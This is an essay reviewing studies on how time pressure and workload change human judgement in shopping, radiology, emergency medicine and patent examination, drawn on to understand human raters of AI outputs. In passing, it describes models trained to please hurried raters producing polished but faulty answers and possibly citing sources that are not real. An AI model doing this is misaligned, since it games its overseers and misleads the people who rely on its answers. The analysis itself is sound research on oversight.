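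Research on shoppers suggests which visible attributes people turn to under time pressure. Nowlis found in *The effect of time pressure on the choice between brands that differ* that consumers in a hurry more often chose brands of higher perceived quality, and top models with extra features over basic ones. Dhar and Nowlis report in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* that time pressure made people rely more on rules that don't trade one attribute off against another. It also made them give more weight, when deciding whether to choose at all, to features that only one option had. An AI answer with a table or a list of sources that its rival lacks might benefit in the same way, though the sources, unlike most product features, may not be real.

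### When haste does no harm, or favours something else

Not all experiments find that hurried people follow the most noticeable cue. Hults (1989), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Category Accessibility on Decision Making Processes*, used an introductory text to draw attention to one attribute of personal computers, then had people choose between several models. Under time limits, people looked at that attribute more but chose computers that scored highly on it less often. Attention to a feature is not enough to predict the choice, so an experiment on AI outputs has to record which output people pick as well as where they look.

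A simple rule can also be slow to apply. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love, in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both* (2018), compared two shortcuts. One relies on the single best cue that separates the options, while the other counts how many cues favour each. The single-cue rule needs less information, but people took longer to apply it and did worse with it under time pressure, because they had to find the right cue and ignore the others. When the researchers changed the layout to make the best cue easier to find, the result reversed. A hurried rater may therefore count good impressions instead of relying on one. An answer with headings, a confident tone and a citation would add three to that rater's count, even if a careful reader would consider all three minor.

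More time can make judgements worse, although the model assumes that every extra minute improves the reading. Whitaker and Cox gave 21 student radiographers, in three groups of seven, 30 X-ray images to classify as normal or abnormal. Average accuracy was 83% with 15 seconds per image, 78% with 30 seconds and 75% with no limit. Much of the gap arose because students with more time called more normal images abnormal. None of the differences was statistically significant, and in such small groups one weak student can move the average. But the pattern is plausible for faults that trained people see at once, where looking longer may mainly produce doubts.

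Haste has improved some decisions in the laboratory. In *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), people learned from experience how often each of two outcomes followed a cue. In one comparison, time pressure made them predict the more common outcome more often, which improved their accuracy. That fits the weighting model, in which a person with little time to examine a case relies on what is usually true. Maule and Summers also cite experiments in which time pressure made people less sensitive to how a problem was worded and less likely to choose compromise options. These biases seem to need time to develop, so haste can remove one bias while strengthening another.

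Judging by surface quality is reasonable when it correlates with depth quality. People who write carefully often check their facts carefully too, so good prose is some evidence of accuracy for a reader who has no time to check. In the model so far, S and D are unrelated. Suppose instead that each extra point of surface quality comes with half a point of depth quality on average. An output that leads by one point in surface quality is then the better of the pair 86% of the time, instead of 76%.

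A rater who has learned this connection gives polish even more weight. For A and B, the chance of picking B after one minute falls from 10% to 2%, and the rater needs 7.5 minutes instead of five to reach 50%. This habit does little harm while pairs like A and B are rare. But polished, faulty outputs may become common when developers train a model to please hurried raters. The habit would then do more harm, because a rater with one minute has little chance of noticing that the connection no longer holds.

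## What does a heavier workload do to radiologists' errors?

Radiologists who have more scans to read, or less time for each, tend to report fewer abnormalities. Some of the unreported findings would have been false alarms, but others are real cancers and aneurysms. Radiologists' work resembles reviewing AI outputs, because a fault could be anywhere in a scan and calling the scan normal amounts to approving it. Hospital computers log the time of each report, and surgery or a later scan often shows whether the report was right.

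*Burnout and Associated Risk Factors* cites research that found the number of images per radiologist rose almost fourfold between 2009 and 2022, while the number of examinations stayed fairly stable.

### Experiments that set the reading speed

Sokolovskaya and colleagues ran a small but direct test at a hospital in New Jersey. Five experienced radiologists read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, which combine X-rays into cross-sectional images of the body. Each read 12 scans at normal speed and 12 others of similar complexity in half the time. Normal speed averaged 10 minutes 9 seconds per scan (Keen, 2015, *The tradeoff dilemma*). The radiologists made 16 major misses in 60 scans at the faster speed and six in 60 at normal speed. Five of the 16 were in the simplest cases, so haste affected easy cases as well as subtle ones.

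The difference was statistically significant, but the calculation treats the 120 readings as independent, even though two of the five radiologists made more mistakes than the others at both speeds. Four of the five did worse when they read faster. If speed made no difference and each radiologist was equally likely to do better or worse, at least four would do worse about 19% of the time. Keen's account also doesn't include the number of false alarms, so we can't tell whether the radiologists became less able to spot abnormalities or less willing to report them.

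Plessas, Nasser and Hanoch found a similar effect in dentists, who identified fewer abnormalities on X-rays under time pressure in a randomised simulation (*Impact of time pressure on dentists' diagnostic performance*, 2019).

Other experiments found a benefit. Edwards and colleagues (2003) asked 14 radiologists to report on 90 plain X-rays in three batches of 30, each at a different speed. Whitaker and Cox report that the radiologists raised fewer false alarms under pressure. Nearly all of them coped with half their original time, but they said they couldn't keep up that pace.

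In Whitaker and Cox's own small experiment with students, the group with 15 seconds per image was the most accurate. It correctly passed 86% of the normal images, compared with 74% for the group with 30 seconds and 73% for the group with no limit. The groups differed less in the share of abnormalities they found, at 80%, 83% and 76%. The differences weren't statistically significant, but they were in the same direction as those Edwards and colleagues found, with people who had less time reporting fewer abnormalities that weren't there.

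The type of image may explain why haste did more harm in New Jersey. A plain X-ray shows a wrist or an ankle in one or a few pictures, so a radiologist can take in most of it at once. A CT scan has hundreds of images, and a radiologist who runs out of time may not look properly at some of them.

Extremely short viewing times can impair performance even on a single image. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, experts in mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) had lower sensitivity (d′) with half a second per image than with no time limit. The two groups did not differ significantly on a second measure of accuracy.

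### Fewer findings by the fifth scan of the day

*Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) analysed 5,191 CT scans of the colon that seven radiologists had read at two British hospitals. Radiologists use these scans to look for cancers and for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. This requires a long search, in which they scroll through the images or "fly" through a three-dimensional model. Most scans contain nothing of interest.

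Radiologists reported 21.7% of their first colon scans of the day as positive, and later examination or surgery confirmed a polyp or cancer in 12.3% of patients. From the fifth scan onwards, these rates fell to 13.7% and 7.6%. About 90% of the positive reports that doctors followed up were correct, and this share did not change significantly over the day.

If radiologists had applied a stricter criterion for reporting findings, a larger share of their remaining findings should have been correct, because they would have dropped the most doubtful ones first, and those are the most likely to be false. But ending the search early reduces both true and false findings, because the radiologist misses whatever is in the uninspected part of the colon, whether it's a polyp or something that only looks like one.

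This illustrative table applies Obaro and colleagues' rates to 1,000 scans in each column. It assumes that 250 of the patients in each column have a polyp or cancer, and that 90% of positive reports on the first scan are correct, including reports that nobody followed up. The last two columns reach the same number of positive reports in different ways.

| | First scan of the day | Later scan, search ended early | Later scan, stricter criterion only |
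|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reports | 217 | 137 | 137 |
| Correct | 195 | 123 | 133 |
| False alarms | 22 | 14 | 4 |
| Share of positive reports that are correct | 90% | 90% | 97% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.66 | 2.06 | 2.66 |
| Criterion c | 0.56 | 1.05 | 1.25 |

Stopping the search early therefore lowers the calculated sensitivity and raises the calculated criterion, even if the radiologist judges everything they look at exactly as before. The observed share of about 90% fits the middle column better than the last one. In laboratory experiments that Obaro and colleagues cite, radiologists who flew through the colon faster saw less of its lining and found fewer polyps, which also supports this reading.

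However, the evidence has gaps. Doctors followed up only 591 of the 892 positive reports. Judging by the published confidence intervals, there were about 1,000 fifth or later scans, with probably fewer than 100 followed-up findings. That is too few findings to rule out a rise of several percentage points in the share that were correct. The later scans may also have contained fewer polyps, for instance if staff moved urgent cases to the front of the queue, but this is less likely because both hospitals normally reported scans in date order.

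Shorter reading times do not fully explain the decline in findings. At one hospital, average reading time fell from 19.9 minutes for the first scan to 16.4 minutes for the fifth and later ones. At the other, the time spent on scans with no reported polyp stayed constant through the day, yet findings declined similarly. Tiredness or wandering attention could reduce findings without changing reading time. Radiologists who spent longer than their colleagues on negative scans found more polyps, but this effect was small and the comparison included only seven radiologists.

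Breast screening in Norway showed a different pattern from the colon scans. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million mammogram readings by 148 radiologists, who worked in batches. Between the 10th and 150th mammogram in a batch, the estimated rate of correct positive readings fell by about 8%, from 4.0 to 3.7 per 1,000. False alarms fell by about 20%, from 5.4% to 4.3% of readings. Sensitivity d′ works out at about 2.8 at both points, while the criterion rises from 0.21 to 0.33. This is what we would expect if the radiologists could distinguish cancers as well as before but required more evidence to call a mammogram positive.

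Median reading time fell from 35 to 23 seconds over the same stretch, but the researchers attributed only 17% of the decline in correct positive readings to it. They counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist who read the same mammogram had flagged it, so these figures exclude cancers that both overlooked.

Backmann and colleagues excluded the first three mammograms of each batch from this analysis because those contained unusually many cancers. They suspected that the radiologists' colleagues had pointed out suspicious cases for early reading. Including them would have made the radiologists' performance seem to decline much faster than it did.

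Radiologists' decisions can also change over shorter stretches of work. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, studied more than 170,000 cases at an English screening centre. Radiologists recalled women for further tests more often in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. A review of batch sizes in *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* describes the same trend in a faster form of breast MRI, where radiologists raised fewer false alarms and found fewer cancers as batches grew. Radiologists may more often respond by applying a stricter criterion for flagging a case when they can see an image almost at once, while an incomplete search matters more when they have to scroll through a large scan.

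### Overlooked findings and misjudged ones

Radiologists distinguish between two types of error. In a perceptual error, they fail to notice an abnormality that most readers would consider clearly visible. In an interpretive error, they notice it but draw the wrong conclusion, such as mistaking an aneurysm for a harmless malformation. Perceptual errors are more common, and an incomplete search should increase them in particular.

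*Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* (Patel, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) compared 190 perceptual errors with 64 interpretive errors in scans of the brain, head, neck and spine. The perceptual errors occurred on shifts when radiologists read faster (6.0 cases an hour, versus 5.0 for interpretive errors) and later in the shift (after about 24 cases on average, versus 18).

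The study included only errors, so it can't show whether fast reading raised the number of perceptual errors or lowered the number of interpretive ones. The mix of scans could also explain part of the difference. Errors on MRI scans, which are often more complex, were more likely to be interpretive than errors on CT scans. A shift with many simple CT scans could therefore have both a faster pace and a larger share of perceptual errors, even if nobody hurried.

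*Impact of Shift Volume on Neuroradiology Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Paydar and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a second hospital. In 84% of the 654 reports with errors, the error was perceptual. Radiologists read an average of 49.5 scans on shifts when they made a perceptual error and 43.3 on shifts when they made an interpretive one.

The same study also found that shifts with an error had an average of 46.6 scans, compared with 34.1 for shifts without one. That gap looks large, but much of it would appear even if workload had no effect. Imagine one shift with 20 scans and another with 80, and an error rate of one in 100 on both. Four-fifths of the errors will occur on the longer list, so the average error comes from a shift with 68 scans, although the average shift has 50. For any set of shifts with mean volume μ and standard deviation s, a constant error rate per scan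 gives

$$\text{average volume at an error} = \mu + \frac{s^2}{\mu}$$

The mean and spread of the shifts without errors give an expected value of about 44 scans, only slightly below the observed 46.6. Interpretive errors came from shifts of about the expected size, while perceptual errors came from busier shifts. This suggests that a heavy workload mainly makes radiologists overlook more findings.

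The formula also undermines the evidence on volume from one of the largest studies in the field. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy* covers 2.9 million examinations from a company that reads scans remotely. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, against 68 for all shifts. But volumes varied so much that shifts with a major error would average about 121 even if the error rate were constant. The study's evidence on shift length is better, because errors peaked between the 10th and 12th hours, though tiredness could cause that without any shortage of time.

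A smaller Dutch study needs the same caution. AuntMinnie's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* reports that Kasalak and colleagues found radiologists made 49 CT errors on days when their workload averaged 121% of usual. Radiologists have more opportunities for error on busy days, and 15 of the 49 errors came on days with less work than usual.

A later analysis of the hospital database that the 654 reports came from avoids this problem by dividing errors by the number of scans. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, found 1.34 errors per 1,000 scans on shifts of up to 19 scans, 1.88 on shifts of 20 to 28, and 2.6 on shifts of more than 28. When they divided the shifts more finely, the rate reached 3.03 for 67 to 90 scans, then fell to 2.07 for 91 or more, where they had little data. They describe the highest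 rate as "226% higher" than the lowest, but it is 126% higher (2.26 times as high).

This is the strongest evidence here that errors per scan rise with volume, though the size of the increase is uncertain. The researchers chose the cut-offs that separated the groups most sharply, which tends to exaggerate differences. They counted only errors that colleagues detected, through corrected reports and a review of three random scans per shift. Shifts lasted from 6 to 12 hours, so a higher volume could mean a longer shift rather than less time per scan. But busy shifts may contain more simple scans, in which case the true effect on scans of equal difficulty would be larger than the recorded one.

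Tiredness can reduce accuracy even when everyone has the same cases. *Fatigue in radiology* describes an experiment in which 40 radiologists and trainees looked for bone fractures before and after a normal workday. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Eye-tracking lets researchers divide overlooked findings further. Patel and colleagues list three kinds: the radiologist never looks directly at the abnormality, looks at it too briefly to recognise it, or looks at it for longer but dismisses it. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, more than a third of missed cancers follow an incomplete search, in which the radiologist never looks at the area around the cancer.

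*Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection* (2026) counted a missed tumour as a search error if the radiologist looked at it for less than two seconds, and as a decision error if they looked for longer. The findings changed with the threshold. A radiologist who looks at a tumour for one second may have seen it clearly and rejected it, or their gaze may have been passing over it on the way to something else.

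### Why errors can go with longer readings

Hospital records often show that radiologists spent at least as long on scans with errors as on other scans, although reading times should be shorter if haste causes errors. *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2023) compared 564 scans that contained an error with 1,019 that didn't, matched by radiologist and type of examination. The scans with errors took an average of 16.3 minutes to read, and the others took 14.8. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as shift volume and weekend work. Errors were also more likely on busier shifts. Scans with errors came from shifts averaging 50.0 scans, compared with 45.4 for the others. Busy shifts give radiologists more opportunities to make errors, but this doesn't distort the result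 because the study compared individual scans.

Such results can hide a harmful effect of haste, because difficult scans both take longer to read and produce more errors. Even if hurrying halved the reading time and doubled the error rate for easy and hard scans alike, slower readings could still have a higher error rate overall because more of them would be of hard scans. The argument for taking the results at face value is that slow reading may reflect doubt, distraction or poor skill, which more time doesn't cure.

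| | Minutes per scan | Scans | Scans with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy scans, normal pace | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Hard scans, normal pace | 20 | 100 | 6 |
| Easy scans, hurried | 5 | 100 | 2 |
| Hard scans, hurried | 10 | 100 | 12 |

Hurrying doubled the errors in every comparison of similar scans. Yet the scans with errors took longer on average, 12.4 minutes against 11.2 for the others, so the averages alone make slow reading look riskier. Matching scans by type of examination only partly accounts for differences in difficulty, since brain MRIs range from routine scans to ones that show the aftermath of three operations.

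Stefan Lazic, a London radiologist, matched scans more closely, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020). He paired each of 57 scans that had a missed finding with another scan read by the same person, of the same body part, for a similar medical reason and at a similar time of day. CT scans with a missed finding took 25.8 minutes to read and their controls took 25.0. For X-rays, the times were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant. But there were only 27 pairs of CT scans and their reading times varied widely, so the data are compatible with readers having spent anywhere from about eight minutes less to almost ten minutes more on the CT scans where they missed something.

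Muroff and Berlin concluded in a 2019 review that nobody had established a credible connection between a radiologist's speed and accuracy. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, they objected that many studies involve few radiologists and few scans, and that it is hard to account for fatigue, distractions and the length of the workday. These are fair criticisms of the New Jersey experiment, among others.

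But they also concluded that speed does not influence accuracy, since both fast and slow radiologists can be accurate. Comparing different radiologists doesn't show how time pressure affects any one of them. A specialist who reads quickly because they have seen thousands of similar scans may still make more errors when a full queue forces them to read twice as fast. The later figures on errors per 1,000 scans also weaken the claim that workload doesn't matter, though they don't isolate speed.

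### Why people miss rare abnormalities more often

Radiologists may also miss abnormalities because they seldom see one. People looking for a target are more likely to miss it when it is rare, even if they have as much time as they want. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that well under 1% of cases contain a target in some kinds of cancer screening and in airport baggage checks.

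*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal screening work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. Later, six of the 14 read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours, so half the cases they saw there had cancer.

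| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases wrongly reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The 15 cancers that the clinic missed were mostly findable. All six laboratory readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The clinic had fewer false alarms, which fits a stricter criterion, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the published rates, was lower in the clinic, so radiologists may also have ended some searches sooner.

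The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, the opposite of what happened. But knowing that someone will check every answer may make people more alert.

A higher criterion for calling a case abnormal can be sensible when abnormalities are rare. If 1% of cases contain cancer, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, a radiologist should call a case abnormal only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to appear in a breast with cancer as in a normal one. Screening departments consider misses worse, so the habit of raising the criterion for rare things, which works well in everyday life, can lead radiologists to miss too many cancers.

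Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets more often. One explanation is that rare targets lower the quitting threshold, the amount of searching a person does before deciding that nothing is there. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, point out that this can't directly explain misses when people continuously monitor a moving display, since they have no separate search to end. They argue that people in such tasks need a stronger signal before they respond to a rare target.

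Feedback could help people set a better quitting threshold, but in real searches they rarely learn what they missed. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, suggest that people instead rely on how long their successful searches took. If they find only the easy targets, which take little time to find, this would encourage them to stop too early.

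The prevalence effect also complicates the studies of workload. A radiologist who has read 100 normal mammograms in a row has reason to expect another normal one, and may become less willing to report a cancer even if they aren't tired or rushed. Backmann and colleagues consider this a possible reason for part of the decline within a batch.

### What carries over to judging text and code

A reviewer can also search a long document or program incompletely. If a fault is equally likely to be on any line of a 1,000-line code change, a reviewer who reads 600 lines will miss at least 40% of the faults, however good their judgement. They will also raise about 40% fewer false alarms, so a developer who checks only the rejected changes would find the reviewer's objections as accurate as before. To detect the decline, someone would have to recheck a sample of the approved changes, just as confirming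 polyps in the British hospitals could not show what radiologists had missed on the scans they called normal.

The prevalence effect may also carry over to the review of AI outputs, although these studies didn't test it on text or code. As AI systems make fewer mistakes, reviewers could become more likely to miss those that remain. Like any shift in criterion, this would affect reviewers who approve an agent's work more than raters who compare two answers.

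Radiologists' perceptual errors are a weaker guide to how raters miss factual mistakes. A radiologist usually has the evidence of a tumour on the screen, but a false figure can look just like a true one. A rater may read the figure carefully and understand it, yet be unable to spot the mistake without opening a source. Eye-tracking would record a long look and a wrong decision, even though the rater erred for lack of outside information.

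Time limits can greatly reduce accuracy in tasks of that kind. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered medical questions, first unaided and then with a system for searching the medical literature. Under low time pressure, using the system raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 65%. Under high time pressure, using the same system raised it only from 31% to 41%.

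The radiology studies support the prediction that overloaded reviewers will approve more faulty work. They are least informative about a preference for polish, because the radiologists never had to choose between a better-looking option with a hidden flaw and a worse-looking one without it. Experiments with text are needed to test whether hurried raters prefer the more fluent of two answers.

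## How do emergency doctors decide when the department is crowded?

Crowding changes what emergency doctors choose to do, but there is less evidence that it makes them worse at telling who is seriously ill. In some hospitals they admit more patients when the department is busy, and in others fewer. Unlike a radiologist, who has to judge the scan on the screen, an emergency doctor who is unsure can order a test or admit the patient for observation. A busy doctor may use these options more if they save time, or less if they take longer than sending the patient home.

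Here, a miss means discharging a patient who needed a hospital bed, and a false alarm means admitting one who didn't.

### When busy doctors admit more patients

*Gatekeeping under Congestion* (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, 2017) analysed more than 350,000 visits to the emergency department of an English teaching hospital. It counted an admission as avoidable if the patient left within 24 hours with no recorded treatment, and a discharge as wrongful if the patient came back within seven days and was admitted. For each standard deviation increase in crowding, avoidable admissions rose by 7.7% and wrongful discharges fell by 3.3%, although the fall was only borderline statistically significant.

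The same researchers later compared very quiet conditions with very crowded ones, two standard deviations below and above the average (Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes, *Gatekeeping, Fast and Slow*, 2020). They estimated that crowding raised unnecessary admissions by 27.1% and cut wrongful discharges by 17.2%. The table shows these estimates as numbers of patients, assuming that 3,000 of every 10,000 patients need admission and that the average error rates are midway between the rates in the two conditions.

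| Per 10,000 patients | Very quiet | Very crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary admissions (false alarms) | 440 | 559 |
| Wrongful discharges (misses) | 101 | 84 |
| All errors | 541 | 643 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 3.36 | 3.32 |
| Criterion c | −0.15 | −0.25 |

On these figures, doctors make 19% more errors in a crowded department, although their sensitivity hardly changes. They mainly need less evidence before admitting someone, and make about seven extra unnecessary admissions for each wrongful discharge they avoid. That may be reasonable, since a wrongful discharge can be fatal. But unnecessary admissions expose patients to infections and falls, and fill beds when the hospital can least spare them.

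The error counts omit patients who were wrongly discharged and then went to a different hospital. They also include patients kept overnight for observation without treatment, which may have been a sensible precaution.

Doctors at this hospital had two reasons to admit patients when in doubt. The government wanted 95% of patients to leave the emergency department within four hours. The hospital could be fined £200 for each breach, and admitting a patient ended the four-hour count. Doctors also feared blame for a wrongful discharge, and one told the researchers that "no one has ever been sued for admitting a patient to the hospital".

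The hospital also had a small decision unit, where doctors could send uncertain cases for up to 24 hours. Freeman and colleagues estimated that without it, unnecessary admissions would have been 14.3% higher and wrongful discharges 29.6% higher. The unit seems to have improved sensitivity, since it reduced both errors. Patients there got both more time and a senior doctor's decision, and the unit still reduced unnecessary admissions after the researchers accounted for the extra time.

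*The effect of overcrowding in emergency departments on the admission rate*, a Korean study, also found that crowding was associated with more admissions. The increase was largest among the least urgent patients. Admissions did not change significantly for the two most urgent groups, whom doctors would probably admit anyway. *Risk Factors for Hospital Admissions Among Emergency Department Patients* reports a marginal increase.

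### When a full department leads to fewer admissions

Abir, Goldstick and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the impact of emergency department crowding on disposition patterns*, found the opposite at an American teaching hospital, where crowding lowered the odds of admission by 7%, roughly the difference between admitting 37% and 35% of patients. They analysed 111,529 visits and called an hour crowded if occupancy was in the top tenth for that hour of the day. They therefore compared patients seen at 7 p.m. on a crowded evening with others seen at 7 p.m., when doctors are usually at the same stage of their shifts.

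Patients discharged in crowded hours had slightly lower odds of returning within 14 days than other patients (odds ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.02), and those who did return had about the same odds of admission (1.04, 0.87 to 1.24). This is reassuring, because more patients should have come back if doctors had sent home more people who needed to be admitted. It doesn't rule out harm, though, since the records don't show visits to other hospitals, and patients who have just waited in one crowded department may well try another.

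One possible explanation for the lower admission rate is boarding, which means keeping admitted patients in the emergency department until a bed is free elsewhere in the hospital. Admitting a patient who then has to board doesn't clear a space. Crowding lowered the odds of admission by 10% in hours with many boarders and by a non-significant 4% in other hours, but the difference could be due to chance. The odds of admission were also higher overall when there were many boarders, which the explanation does not predict. Perhaps more seriously ill patients came in on those days.

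Swedish studies disagree about whether a shortage of beds affects whether patients are admitted. Blom, Jonsson and colleagues (2014), in *The probability of patients being admitted from the emergency department*, found that admission became less likely as a hospital filled up. Tolestam Heyman, Engström and colleagues (2020), in *Likelihood of admission to hospital from the emergency department*, concluded that this link is not universal.

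### Why pressure can move the criterion either way

A simple decision rule can produce both patterns. Let p be the chance that a patient needs admission, M the harm of a wrongful discharge and U the harm of an unnecessary admission. Admitting takes the doctor t_A minutes and discharging takes t_D. Each minute has a value λ, which rises when other patients are waiting. Admission is then the better choice if

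$$p > \frac{U + \lambda\,(t_A - t_D)}{M + U}$$

Suppose a wrongful discharge is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary admission, so M is 9 and U is 1. When the department is quiet and λ is close to zero, the doctor should admit anyone with at least a 10% chance of needing a bed. If crowding raises λ to 0.02, the threshold falls to 6% when admitting saves 20 minutes and rises to 14% when it takes 20 minutes longer, even though the doctor's assessment of the patient is the same.

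Time pressure would likewise bias people reviewing AI work towards whichever decision is quickest. A reviewer who can pass a doubtful output to a specialist with one click may escalate too often, while one who has to write up every objection may approve too often.

### Do busy doctors order more tests or fewer?

Busy doctors might order more scans, as a shortcut that replaces careful conversation and examination, or fewer, because scans take time. Martini, Monas and Hodgson (2026), in *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department*, tested both hypotheses on 287,925 visits to a hospital in Arizona, where an automatic rotation assigned patients to 77 doctors. They measured load by a patient's place in the doctor's day, from first to 17th, and adjusted for age, urgency, main complaint and time of arrival.

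| Type of scan | First patient | 17th patient | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT with contrast dye | 21.8% | 19.6% | 10% |
| Ultrasound | 9.9% | 9.2% | 7% |
| Plain X-ray | 44.2% | 42.6% | 4% |
| CT without contrast dye | – | – | None |

These results support the hypothesis that doctors order fewer tests to save time. The largest fall was in CT with contrast, for which staff have to insert a drip, check a blood test and give the dye. CT without contrast is quicker, and doctors often use it for suspected strokes and head injuries. The overall effect was small. The study has no data on patient outcomes, so the scans doctors didn't order may have been either unnecessary or important.

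The measure of load is another weakness because it doesn't show how many patients a doctor was treating at once. A 17th patient also usually arrives near the end of a shift, when a doctor may avoid a slow scan because a colleague would have to deal with the result. Martini and colleagues could not separate this end-of-shift effect from the effect of workload.

Most earlier studies found more imaging when departments were busier. Many of them measured crowding across the whole department, which can make it hard to tell a change in doctors' habits from a change in patients. *Impact of time-of-shift on diagnostic service requests in a pediatric emergency department* found that test requests rose by more than 10% in the last four hours of a 12-hour shift, which fits the shortcut hypothesis better.

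Chan (2018), in *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, also studied how emergency doctors behave near the end of a shift. Doctors accepted fewer new patients and spent less time on those they did accept, but their care cost more, perhaps because doctors were using the hospital's resources in place of their own time. However, wanting to go home is a different kind of pressure from having a full waiting room.

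Comparisons within a shift can mislead if doctors choose their own patients. In *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients*, patients seen at the end of a shift were on average five years younger than those seen at the start, and had fewer other illnesses. These later patients might need fewer tests even if pressure had no effect on doctors. The Arizona study largely avoids this problem because patients were assigned to doctors by automatic rotation.

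### Crowding, boarding and recorded errors

Crowding and boarding can occur separately in an emergency department. In *Emergency Department Boarding, Crowding, and Error*, Kolikof, Shaw and colleagues (2025) examined both in 250,049 visits to a Boston hospital over five years. A committee had identified errors in 1,238 of these visits, about 0.5%.

Patients who boarded had a recorded error rate of 0.67%, compared with 0.36% for those who didn't. After adjustment for age, gender and urgency, boarders still had a 60% higher rate. But the number of other people boarding made no difference. In the most crowded quarter of visits, the adjusted error rate was 19% lower than in the least crowded quarter.

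Boarders stay longer, so there is more time for something to go wrong. The committee also automatically reviewed every patient who moved from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours. Only admitted patients could meet that criterion, and the comparison group probably included many people who went home, so some of the excess among boarders may come from closer checking.

Uneven recording could also explain the result for crowding. The committee relied partly on reports from staff, who may not have time to file them on a busy day. If crowding made staff record 19% fewer of their errors, the true error rate would be the same in crowded and quiet conditions. If they recorded 40% fewer, the true rate would be 35% higher when the department was crowded. Kolikof and colleagues also suggest more favourable explanations, such as extra vigilance or fresh teams starting work as the department fills.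 They measured crowding when the patient arrived, which may have been hours before the error.

### Interruptions, multitasking and poor sleep

Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018), in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*, avoided the problem of unreported errors by watching doctors at work. Observers followed 36 emergency doctors in Sydney for 120 hours and saw 28 of them write 239 medication orders. A pharmacist who did not know what the observers had seen checked each order and found 181 procedural errors, such as an unapproved abbreviation, and 27 clinical errors, such as a drug unsuitable for a patient with Parkinson's disease.

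| Condition | Clinical errors | Procedural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted while prescribing | 2.8 times (1.2 to 6.5) | 1.1 times (0.8 to 1.5) |
| Multitasking while prescribing | 1.9 times (0.8 to 4.7) | 1.9 times (1.4 to 2.6) |
| Less sleep than usual | 16.4 times (4.8 to 55.8) | 1.3 times (0.8 to 2.3) |

The figures compare error rates with and without each condition, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Interruptions were associated with more clinical errors but hardly any more procedural ones. An interrupted doctor's prescription could therefore look as tidy as any other and still be more likely to contain the wrong drug or dose. Multitasking was clearly associated only with procedural errors. The estimate for clinical errors was just as high, but the study recorded only 27 of them, too few to tell whether the association was real.

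The figure for sleep is the least certain because doctors reported less sleep than usual after only 11 observation sessions, so a few bad prescriptions could have changed it a lot. The department's workload, measured as patients per doctor and weighted by urgency, had no detectable link with either type of error. This suggests that tiredness and broken concentration may do harm that a simple measure of workload doesn't capture.

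Interruptions may not have caused all of the extra errors. Colleagues may interrupt a doctor more often about complicated patients, whose prescriptions are also easier to get wrong. The three diagnosis experiments mentioned earlier found no effect of interruptions. In another simulation, emergency doctors had to stop listening to a student's case report to check heart tracings for signs of a heart attack. Switching tasks did not affect their accuracy (*Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*). Direct evidence from real departments is scarce, since only one of the 19 studies reviewed in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* examined task errors.

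Doctors' own impressions may be a poor substitute for such evidence. In *Multitasking behaviors and provider outcomes in emergency department physicians*, Augenstein, Schneider and colleagues (2021) observed doctors in a German hospital during 90-minute sessions. Those who multitasked more reported more stress, but in a second round of observations they also felt more aware of what was going on around them. The researchers didn't measure errors, so they couldn't check whether these doctors really were more aware.

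## What do examiners, inspectors and clinic doctors do when time per case shrinks?

Examiners, inspectors and clinic doctors with less time per case tend to give whichever verdict takes less work to justify. To reject an application, a US patent examiner has to find evidence against it and explain in writing why that evidence rules out a patent. If they find no grounds for rejection in time, they have to grant the patent, even if they suspect it should be refused. Less time can therefore lead to more approvals even if the examiner's opinion of the application stays the same.

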